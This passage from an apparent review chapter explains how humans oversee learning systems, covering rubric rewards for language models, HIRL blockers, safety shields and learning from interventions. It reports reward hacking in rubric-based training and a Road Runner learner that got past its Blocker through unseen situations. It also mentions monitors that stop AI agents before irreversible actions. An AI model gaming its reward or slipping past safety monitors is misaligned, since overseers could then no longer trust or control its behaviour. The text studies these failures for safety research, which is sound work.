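White and colleagues tested novices more directly by having 20 of them each teach one of three simulated robots. Each person spent 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips and 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad, in random order. Rating, unlike comparing, requires the overseer to set a threshold between good and bad. The participants still found rating less demanding, and gave about 14 ratings a minute, against fewer than nine comparisons.

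In the best runs, the novices who worked with Hopper taught it a backflip with both ratings and comparisons, which gives DeepMind's claim some support. On the two tasks with a score, however, an expert's feedback produced better learners than the novices' feedback did, whichever method was used. The novices' results also varied widely. When the task was to run as fast as possible, most of their learners finished with a reward above 20, but one finished below −10. White and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the task, even though everyone had watched sample videos of good and bad behaviour.

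The evidence that expertise helps is weak. The expert was one of the authors, who knew the method as well as the task, and each expert result comes from a single run. The study does show that most novices can teach a simple movement once they have seen what it should look like. But almost anyone can recognise running fast or flipping over, which is not true of a correct dose of medicine.

### From ranked answers to rubrics

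Language model developers adapted the method by having people rank written answers instead of clips. They trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters did not need to be able to write the answers, but they had to recognise which was better. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that reward models trained on such preferences need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Rankings do not include the raters' reasons, so the reward model has to infer them.

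In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer without a rater. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses rubrics to train models on tasks without such a check. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written for one question, and an answer either meets or fails each criterion. A specialist writes down beforehand what a good or bad answer contains, so she no longer has to judge each answer herself. A language model, called the verifier, checks the answers against her list.

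HealthBench is a large example from medicine. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Gunjal and colleagues put the number of criteria at 48,000, or nearly ten per conversation. They turn a rubric into a reward with the formula

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls, which an answer meets by avoiding a mistake, 0.9.

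One of their rubrics covers how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because a rapid full correction is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, worth 5.3 points in all. An answer that recommends about 150 units and explains the danger, but shows no working, scores 2.6 points, for a reward of 0.49. An answer that states the formula, cites the patient's data, notes how severe the condition is and recommends all 780 units scores 2.0 points, for a reward of 0.38, so the dangerous answer does only slightly worse. In a second version of the method, which worked better on the whole, the verifier reads the entire rubric and gives a single grade.

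Gunjal and colleagues used this second version to compare several ways of bringing medical knowledge into training. They trained a small language model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A verifier's overall grade, with no rubric or expert answer | 23.9% |
| A verifier's grade by comparison with an expert answer | 31.7% |
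| A rubric by a language model working alone | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric by a language model that had seen an expert answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics taught the model far more than copying expert answers did. Part of the gap comes from the training method, because only the model that copied never practised. The third row is a fairer comparison because expert answers also served as a standard for practice there, and the physicians' rubrics were ahead by only three points. HealthBench also grades answers with physicians' rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) provides some evidence from human judges. Machine-learning experts preferred the research plans of a rubric-trained model to those of the original model in 70 percent of their assessments.

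### What the writer of a rubric must know

Someone ranking two answers can compare them directly, but someone writing a rubric has to put her standard into words before seeing any answers. She must know what a good answer contains, how much each part matters and which mistakes are likely. Knowing what a good answer contains is close to knowing how to demonstrate one, which explains why a language model wrote better rubrics when it had an expert's answer to work from.

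Anticipating mistakes may be the hardest part of writing a rubric, and people don't have to do it to recognise a bad answer. In one test, Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from rubrics that a language model had written, and the model trained with the rubrics scored 37.2 percent with or without the pitfalls. They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer must foresee a model's most common or most serious errors, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

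A model in training will exploit whatever the rubric's writer left out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with no negatively weighted criteria. Some of the apparent gains came from verifier errors. With a weak verifier in medicine, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 percent of newly credited criteria early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a strong verifier, the share stayed at about 15 to 21 percent.

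A better verifier did not solve the other problem, which was in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All these judges were language models, so the experiment does not show what physicians or scientists would have preferred.

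Since specialists' time is expensive, many researchers have language models write the rubrics. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested how well model-written rubrics substitute for physicians' rubrics on 105 HealthBench questions. They had a model edit its answers until they met every criterion in a model-written rubric, and separately until they failed every one, then checked both versions against the physicians' rubric. The answers edited to fail lost between 55 and 70 percent of the physicians' criteria they had met before. The answers edited to pass gained almost nothing, except that rubrics by Claude Opus 5 brought a clear gain of 11 percent of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had missed.

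A likely reason is that the original answers already contained what both physicians and models think of, so removing it lowered scores on either rubric. The criteria the answers missed were more often ones that only physicians or only models had thought of. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly finds that models capture the general intent of human rubrics but miss their fine-grained clinical detail. A model-written rubric can therefore help detect when answers get worse, but it is a poor guide to improving good answers.

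When Skalnes and colleagues used physicians' rubrics to compare physicians' own answers with answers meant to be poor, the physicians' answers were rated better only about 60 percent of the time. A language model wrote the poor answers by following the rubric for an unrelated question, so some may have been decent. Physicians may also expect things in an answer that they leave out when writing one, just as the student drivers preferred a more defensive style than their own.

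*Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for generating and refining rubrics automatically, but recommends that human experts always review the result. It notes that reviewing takes far less time than starting from scratch. A draft rubric, like a critique written by a model, gives the specialist something to correct, but she still has to notice what is missing from it.

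## What must an overseer know to block a disaster?

An overseer should need to know less to block a disaster than to write a good rubric. The lookout on the delivery grid knew exactly which moves led into a pit, and she did not need to know where the parcel was going. An overseer in a real task will know less precisely what each action leads to, and Abel and colleagues worked out how imprecise her knowledge can be before she blocks the wrong actions.

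### How wrong can the overseer be?

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true value of an action if the best possible play follows it, and $Q_H(s,a)$ the overseer's estimate. The theorem assumes only that none of her estimates is off by more than some number $\beta$:

$$|Q^*(s,a)-Q_H(s,a)|\le\beta\quad\text{for every state and action.}$$

In each state, the overseer finds the action she rates highest and blocks every action she rates more than $2\beta$ below it. This rule never blocks the best action, and any action it lets through is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best.

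Suppose the delivery robot can go down one floor by lift, ramp or stairs, and the overseer's estimates are all off by 1, so $\beta=1$.

| Way down | True value | Overseer's estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | 9 | allow |
| Ramp | 7 | 8 | allow |
| Stairs | 2 | 3 | block |

Her highest estimate is 9, so the threshold is $9-2=7$ and she blocks only the stairs. The robot may still take the ramp, which is 3 worse than the lift.

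The proof has two steps. Let $a^*$ be the best action. Its estimate is at least $Q^*(s,a^*)-\beta$. No other action is truly worth more than $a^*$, so no estimate can exceed $Q^*(s,a^*)+\beta$. The estimate for $a^*$ is therefore within $2\beta$ of the highest one, and the overseer lets it through. For any other action $a$ that she lets through,

$$Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_H(s,a)-\beta\;\ge\;\max_{a'}Q_H(s,a')-3\beta\;\ge\;Q_H(s,a^*)-3\beta\;\ge\;Q^*(s,a^*)-4\beta .$$

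A narrower margin could block the best action. If the ramp were worth 9.9 and the overseer rated it at 10.9, a margin of 1 would make her block the lift.

On the delivery grid, the rule tolerates very large errors. The penalty for a fall is 200 and the reward for a delivery is at most 1, so every move into a pit is more than 200 worse than the best alternative. The rule is certain to block all four of these moves as long as $\beta$ is no more than 50. A lookout who doesn't know about the parcel and rates every safe move at 0 is within this limit, even if she thinks the penalty for a fall is only 150. The navigator has to tell a Q-value of 0.59 from one of 0.53 at B1, and she can be sure of ranking them correctly only if her estimates are within about 0.03 of the true values.

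### From one action to a whole run

The equation in the paper claims more than the proof shows. It states that the learner's total future reward is never more than $4\beta$ below the best possible, but the proof covers only the loss from a single action. A learner can make a small mistake at every step. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of playing perfectly from state $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ the value of following the learner's policy. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, discounted in the usual way:

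$$V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,4\beta=\frac{4\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss can reach $40\beta$, and with 0.99 it can reach $400\beta$.

The loss can be this large even on a machine with two buttons, where the first gives 4 points per press, the second gives nothing, and the learner keeps pressing forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing the first button is worth 40. Pressing the second once and then switching to the first is worth 36. An overseer with $\beta=1$ may rate the two buttons at 39 and 37. Because these differ by only 2, she blocks neither, and a learner that always presses the second button earns 0 instead of 40. Under the paper's equation, the loss could be at most 4.

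This matters little for preventing disasters. If a disastrous action is more than $4\beta$ worse than the best alternative, the overseer blocks it every time, no matter how long the run is. But blocking alone does not make the learner near-optimal, because the learner may keep choosing poor actions that the overseer allows.

### Three Atari games

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in a simple ball-catching game. The overseer was a program that stopped the learner whenever its paddle was about to exceed a speed limit. A second learner could break the limit but received a large penalty each time. By the end it played almost as well as the blocked learner, but its total reward over all of training was about five times worse.

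In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people oversee a learner, aiming for it to master a game without a single catastrophe. A catastrophe is something the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian even once. Reinforcement learning alone cannot achieve this, because a learner without prior knowledge has to try an action, or a similar one, to find out that it is bad.

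Their method, HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), has three phases.

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours. When the learner is about to do something catastrophic, she sends a safe action to the game instead, and the learner receives a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker trains on the record of what she blocked and what she let pass. The researchers set its threshold low enough that it would rather block a safe action than miss a catastrophic one.
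3. The Blocker takes over from her for good, and the game runs at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Two of the authors acted as overseers. They chose one outcome in each Atari game to count as a catastrophe, since nothing that happens in these games is a real one.

| Game | Catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action | Result under HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | "Up" replaced it | No catastrophes |
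| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing replaced it | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The bird loses a life on Level 1 | The learner had to choose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, it played Pong and Space Invaders well and caused none. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, but one death per 10,000 frames is still a failure by the standard Saunders and colleagues set. They also estimate that harder games would take an impractical amount of human time.

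### Why penalties were not enough

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained a learner that nobody blocked after the human phase ended, though it still received a penalty for every catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the penalty could not be that large because the learning algorithm limited every reward to plus or minus 1. This learner caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not seem to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

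To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the HIRL learner in Pong still attempted a catastrophe after it had learned to play. The Blocker stopped these attempts, but a learner trained with penalties alone would have carried them out.

| How the learner chose its actions | Attempts per episode while still training | Attempts per episode with training switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
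| Always its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choices therefore explain only a few of the attempts. The main cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. A learner that avoids the forbidden zone no longer receives the penalties that taught it to stay out. After this learner had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Under penalties alone, it had to cause a catastrophe from time to time to relearn to avoid them.

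So even after a learner has behaved safely for a long time, an overseer cannot conclude that it no longer needs watching, at least while it is still training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small world with lava. A learner whose actions were never blocked reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

### How a learner got past the Blocker

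In Road Runner, the learner could earn more points by exploiting gaps in the Blocker's training. Dying at the right moment sends the bird back to repeat part of Level 1, where a learner can earn more points than on the harder Level 2. The Blocker at first prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the learner learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker had probably seen few examples like this in training and did not prevent these deaths. The death rate rose almost to the level without any oversight.

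Saunders and colleagues then went through the 20,000 frames on which the Blocker had trained and found mistakes in the human labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the mistakes and trained the Blocker again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so these few corrections account for most of the improvement over the early version. The overseers had defined the catastrophe themselves, so they probably understood it, but they still had to apply that knowledge correctly in thousands of frames.

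The Pong Blocker did much better, stopping every catastrophe by several other learners, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A classifier can learn a zone at the bottom of the screen much more easily than all the ways the bird can meet the coyote.

### Failures that can still be averted at the last moment

According to Saunders and colleagues, the overseers did not need any skill at the games. This is true of the catastrophes the researchers chose, which were all locally avoidable, meaning that the learner could still avert them by changing course just before they happened. For example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. The overseer also had to know what the learner could safely do instead, because another action must replace the blocked one. In Pong and Space Invaders, one simple instruction was always safe. In Road Runner,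 the learner chose again until the Blocker allowed an action, and the Blocker always allowed the one that looked least dangerous.

In Pong, by contrast, the paddle is often too far away to reach the ball just before it goes past, and the critical mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent the loss of a point, the overseer would have to recognise that mistake when it happened, which takes a good understanding of how to play Pong. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car. If it is moving slowly, braking at the last second is enough to avoid an obstacle, but if it is going fast, someone has to see the danger well in advance.

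The same thing can happen on the delivery grid if B1 is covered in ice, so that a robot entering it slides into the pit at C1 whatever it does next. The lookout who watches for moves into a pit will object at B1, when it is too late. The pruning rule does not block any action there, because it compares the actions available in one state, and at B1 they are all equally disastrous. She has to block the move from A1 to B1 instead. Its true value is −180, so if she rates it at 0 because B1 looks ordinary, her error is far above the limit of 50.

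The theorem therefore lets an overseer be vague about how good the safe actions are, but she must know which actions make a disaster unavoidable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training a separate policy for getting out of danger, especially when the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is easier to recognise than the best policy. In Pong, this is true of the forbidden zone but much less true of a lost point.

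### Finding the point of no return

A "shield" is a module that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that shields often depend on extra knowledge, such as a model of how the environment behaves, a predefined set of safe states, or an outside supervisor. If a system has a good enough model, it can work out for itself when a disaster becomes unavoidable, and people only have to recognise the disaster once it has happened.

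Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, do this for robot arms. Their system learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from each action, and a classifier $\ell(s)$ that is negative wherever a failure is visible. It then computes a safety value for every state:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_{a}V(s')\Big\},$$

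where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The value is negative if the failure is already visible, or if every available action leads to a state with a negative value. On the icy grid, B1 gets a negative value because all four moves end in the pit. A1 gets a positive one because the robot can still go down. The calculation also provides a safe action, which is the one that leads to the highest value.

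In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. During one failed attempt, the classifier flagged the failure only at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 attempts, the share in which a red block fell dropped from 36 to 20 percent with this safeguard.

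In a test with a real robot arm and an open bag of sweets, people labelled the frames in which sweets had visibly spilled. They did not have to say when a spill had become inevitable or show the robot how to prevent it. But the world model needed 1,300 recordings of the arm, including 150 in which the arm picked up the bag and spilled the sweets. For a catastrophe that must not happen even once, such recordings would have to come from a simulator.

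The safety value also depends on the accuracy of the world model. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's model on recordings without any right turns, it classed failure as unavoidable in a position where the car could escape only by turning right. The opposite error, classing an unsafe position as safe, is more dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a world model trained without examples of a car entering one forbidden area. The model predicted that a car entering the area would jump to a safe place, so the safeguard detected no danger.

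Their remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks predict the next state, and if their predictions differ too much, the safeguard steers the robot back to familiar situations. They tested this from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

| Safeguard | Failed | Ran out of time | How often the safeguard stepped in |
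|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | never |
| World model alone | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| World model plus a check for unfamiliar situations | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The extra check prevented a third of the remaining failures, but it stepped in about five times as often. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee zero failures.

Once a disaster is unavoidable, a safeguard can still reduce the damage. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train a policy to seek reward in states from which it can still keep to the safety rule, and to minimise the violation in all other states.

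### Classifiers that stand in for the overseer

A classifier that blocks unsafe moves can do well in tests and still let disasters through. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) followed up on HIRL with a learner that plans ahead using a model of its environment. In one task, the learner had to cross a simulated island without stepping into the water. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, the blocker caught every unsafe move in a set of test examples, although about a fifth of the moves it blocked were safe. The learner still ended up in the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times without a blocker. For a learner without a model of its environment, blocking reduced the number only from 188 to 157. Disasters probably got through because a learner reaches situations unlike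 the test examples and can repeat a mistake that the blocker misses.

A safety classifier works better if it is trained before the learner starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tested this on simulated driving tasks. A classifier trained in advance kept violations close to zero. One trained while the learner was running was less effective, because it had to learn from violations as they happened, but it still cut them by 87 and 83 percent compared with two other methods.

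Statistical calibration can limit the share of dangers that a classifier misses, as Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) explain in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The classifier gives every action a danger score, and the designers look at its scores for unsafe actions that were not in its training data. Suppose they have 99 of these scores and will accept a 5 percent chance of missing a new unsafe action. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and the classifier refuses any action that scores at or above it. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 unsafe examples and a limit of 0.1 percent at least 999, but no number of examples brings the limit to zero.

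The guarantee holds only if future dangers resemble the examples. This condition failed in Road Runner, where the learner found a way to die that the Blocker did not recognise. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests safeguards on simulated diabetes patients, also warns against relying too heavily on shields, because their models may fail under disturbances they do not cover.

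A low limit on missed dangers may also force the classifier to refuse many safe actions. Mootz and colleagues group situations and actions that look alike to the classifier. They prove that if it gives one verdict per group and must not miss any recorded danger, it has to refuse every safe action that shares a group with an unsafe one. For example, a classifier on the original delivery grid might detect the robot's column but not its row. Moving right from column B leads into a pit in rows 1 and 2, so the classifier has to refuse this move in all four rows. The robot then never falls, but it can't deliver the parcel. In a simulated navigation task, a separate network trained only on safety labels distinguished safe from unsafe actions better than two designs that relied on the planner's own world model. The robot also reached the most goals with this network.

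Refusing an action is safe only if the robot has something safe to do instead. The overseers in HIRL could rely on "Up" as the safe alternative, but Mootz and colleagues have to assume a backup policy that reliably brings the robot out of danger. They define an unsafe action as one from which this policy cannot recover, so a better backup policy would make more actions safe.

False alarms can also slow learning. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) considers overseers who end the run whenever they step in. If they miss a danger, the learner only gets a weaker warning on average, but if they stop a safe run, it never sees what would have come next. False alarms therefore harm learning more than misses do, although a single miss may allow the disaster the overseer was there to prevent.

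Some false alarms are easy to avoid. *CheckVLA* (2026) trained a risk detector for household-style robot tasks with and without examples of harmless changes, such as differences in appearance. The examples cut needless interventions from 14.8 to 6.5 percent and left the detector about as sensitive to real problems. An overseer labelling data for such a detector should therefore label what looks odd but is harmless, as well as what is dangerous.

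Similar monitors are now used on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer in many steps. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a language model to stop an agent before it does something irreversible. The monitor stopped 59.1 percent of unsafe runs just before the irreversible action. It stopped another 19.5 percent two or more actions early, which can mean that it responded to something unrelated to the harm.

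## Can a system learn a task from the moments when its overseer steps in?

HG-DAgger makes little use of the driver's decision to take over. HIRL penalises the learner when its overseer steps in, but also rewards it for the game's score. Luo and colleagues asked whether a system could learn without the score. In their method, RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), interventions are the only source of reward.

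### Interventions as the only reward

Training with RLIF runs in rounds.

1. The learner acts while the overseer watches. She can take over at any moment, control the system for a few steps and hand it back, as often as she likes.
2. A program gives every step a reward. The step just before she took over gets −1, and all the others, including her own, get 0.
3. The program adds all the steps to one growing dataset, hers alongside the learner's.
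4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the learner on the whole dataset to maximise the total reward, and the next round begins.

The Q-value of an action is now minus the discounted number of interventions to expect after it:

$$Q(s,a)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the overseer steps in right after step }t]\Big].$$

Suppose the delivery robot moves down from A3 to A4, which is a detour, and the overseer takes over at A4. The move from A3 gets −1. The robot has to find a move at A3 that doesn't make her step in, but it doesn't have to copy what she does at A4.

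The algorithm also passes the penalty back to earlier steps. Luo and colleagues used ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99 in their tests on a real robot arm, so a choice that leads to an intervention two seconds later carries $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent, of the penalty. In this way, a car trained with RLIF can learn to avoid the situations that make its safety driver slam on the brakes.

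*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) had already penalised the start of an intervention as heavily as a collision, in a driving simulator. But the cars also received rewards for completing the manoeuvre and for driving smoothly, so somebody still had to specify what good driving was.

### How the simulated overseer decides

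For most of their experiments, Luo and colleagues used programs as overseers. Each follows its own acting policy, $\pi_{\text{exp}}$, when it takes over, and judges the learner by the Q-values of its reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It compares the action it would take itself with the one the learner is taking, and steps in with probability

$$P(\text{step in}\mid s)=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s))>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

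The margin $\delta$ is how much worse the learner's action can be than the overseer's before the overseer objects. With $p=0.95$, the overseer misses one bad action in 20 and interrupts one acceptable action in 20. In practice, Luo and colleagues set the margin as a percentage, with the overseer objecting to actions worth less than 97 percent of its own.

On the delivery grid, the Q-values at A3 are 0.66 for moving right, 0.59 for moving left into the wall, and 0.53 for moving up or down. With a margin of 0.1, an overseer who would move right herself objects to moving up or down but tolerates the bump against the wall. She has to notice a detour of two moves, whereas the lookout only needed to recognise a pit.

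### Weak experts with good judgement

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated robot tasks: turning a pen to a given position with a robot hand, walking on two legs (Walker) and hopping on one leg (Hopper). The table shows the results for each task with the least skilled overseer. The pen scores are success rates in percent, and the others are percentages of a reference expert's score. In the random interventions column, the overseer stepped in at random moments.

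| Task | Overseer's own level | Behaviour cloning | DAgger | RLIF, random interventions | RLIF, interventions by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 10 | 54 | 9 | 28 | 64 |
| Walker | about 20 | 44 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 65 | 20 | 75 | 108 |

The DAgger learners performed close to the level of the overseers they copied, while the RLIF learners far surpassed their own overseers. HG-DAgger did little better than DAgger, scoring 29, 12 and 25. The gap between RLIF and DAgger was often smaller when the overseer was good at the task. With an expert who succeeded at the pen task 90 percent of the time, RLIF scored 88 and DAgger 78.

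Behaviour cloning beat DAgger on all three tasks, probably because of the data the learners started with. Luo and colleagues gave them recordings of expert performance, 50 each for the pen and Hopper tasks and ten for Walker. The weak overseers' corrections seem to have made DAgger's learners worse after a decent start. The RLIF learners had the same recordings, with every reward set to zero, so they had examples of good behaviour before anyone stepped in. These results do not show that a poor performer's interventions are enough by themselves to teach a task.

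The timing of the interventions mattered much more with the weakest Walker overseer than with the strongest. With the weakest, the learner scored 19 when interventions were random and 103 when they followed the rule. With the strongest, it scored 107 and 109. A likely explanation is that a random interruption still penalises only the learner's actions, so the learner is better off acting like the overseer, which is enough to score well if the overseer is skilled.

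The simulated overseers also had an advantage over people because they decided when to step in using a previously trained value function that could score any action. In the main Walker experiments, this function was trained on data from an expert performing at 110 percent of the reference level. Luo and colleagues repeated these experiments with value functions trained on data from weaker experts, which made the overseers worse judges.

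| Overseer's acting level on Walker | Poor judge (10%) | Middling judge (60%) | Excellent judge (110%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| About 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

The overseer's own walking ability hardly mattered if they were an excellent judge. The learner did much worse when the overseer was a poor judge, especially if they also walked poorly.

A person supervised the two tests on a real robot arm, and she could take control at any time by touching a 3D mouse. In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds, or 20 minutes including pauses, it succeeded in all 20 trials. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and after seven rounds it succeeded in 95 percent of trials. Nobody wrote a reward function for either task, and writing one for the cloth task would have been especially hard.

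So a person's sense of when to step in can be good enough to teach a robot. But the person was an experienced user, the arm started with five imperfect demonstrations, and each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so the consequences of a mistake followed within seconds.

### Does the theory explain how the learner surpasses its overseer?

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an RLIF learner can fall short of the best policy. Let $V^*$, $V^{\text{ref}}$ and $V^{\text{exp}}$ be the values, from the start of a run, of the best policy, the reference policy and the overseer's acting policy. If the learner maximises the intervention reward perfectly, its own value $V^{\pi}$ satisfies

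$$V^*-V^{\pi}\;\le\;\min\big\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\big\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a number of at most 1 that measures how often the learner's actions differ from those of the other two policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger has only $V^*-V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum.

Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the reference policy 90 and the overseer's own performance 40, and the last term is 5. An RLIF learner then loses at most 15 and a DAgger learner at most 65. These limits don't support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, because the limits only cap each learner's possible loss. The DAgger learner could still lose 10 while the RLIF learner loses 14. Luo and colleagues also present an example with two actions to show that both limits can be reached, but a method that does badly in one example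 may do well in others.

The intervention rule causes a more serious problem. A learner that copies the overseer exactly always takes the action she would take, so she never has a better one to offer and interrupts only by false alarm. The copy therefore earns the highest possible intervention reward but still loses 60, four times the limit of 15.

The proof in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by using a stricter rule than the one in the main text. There, the overseer also steps in whenever

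$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s))>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta,$$

which means that the learner's action is clearly worse than the reference policy's action, whether or not she would have done better herself.

The two rules give different results when the overseer is the overcautious navigator who always sends the delivery robot along the bottom row. At A3 she would go down, which is worth 0.53, while the best move, going right, is worth 0.66. Suppose she judges by the best route, with a margin of 0.1. Under the rule in the main text, she lets the robot go either down or right. Under the rule in the proof, she stops the robot from going down, although she would have made the same move. The robot then has to learn to go right and ends up navigating better than she does.

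But the theorem also assumes that the overseer would never interrupt her own policy, and under the stricter rule the navigator would interrupt herself at A3. Both assumptions can hold only if her actions are never more than $\delta$ worse than the reference policy's. Over a run, these losses add up to at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, as they do for Abel and colleagues' blocked learner. If this bound is 5 and the reference policy is worth 90, the overseer's own policy must be worth at least 85, so the theorem no longer covers the weak overseers it was meant for.

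Without that assumption, the stricter rule can still guarantee that a learner comes within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the reference policy, provided that the learner avoids every justified intervention and every situation has some action the overseer will accept. The overseer then needs to know what good play is worth in every situation, even if she can't play that well herself, and this is much of what the navigator has to know.

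The learners surpassed their overseers even though the experiments used the more lenient rule, which does not require a learner to improve on its overseer. The rule still allows improvement, because the overseer does not interrupt actions better than her own. The expert recordings in the starting data may have supplied those better actions. The Walker results also agree with only half of the formula. Because the formula takes a minimum, excellence at either judging or performing should make up for weakness at the other. Good judgement did make up for poor performance, and the learner scored 103. But the skilled overseer with poor judgement produced a learner that scored only 79 on average, although these runs varied too much for a firm conclusion.

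### When real people step in

Teegavarapu and colleagues checked such models of the overseer against real people. Eight participants with experience in remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them. The researchers also trained a program to do each task very well, and graded both the people and the robot against its Q-values, which estimate how good each action is.

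People did not react to single bad actions, as the overseers in RLIF do. The robot's latest action was about as good, compared with the best one available, when people stepped in as when they didn't. What set the interventions apart was the recent past. People tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose a model in which an intervention becomes more likely when

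$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<\delta,$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of playing perfectly from state $s$, and $k$ is the number of steps the person looks back. The best fit looked back nine steps and had a threshold of −0.158. Since the threshold is negative, the model responds to a clear loss of ground rather than to a mere pause.

| Model of when people step in | Share of real interventions it predicted | Share of its predictions that were right |
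|---|---|---|
| Recent loss of progress | 61% | 18% |
| A single bad action, as in RLIF | 45% | 11% |
| Chance | 8% | 8% |

The new model is better than the old one, but more than four out of five of its predictions are still wrong. People evidently step in for reasons that neither model covers.

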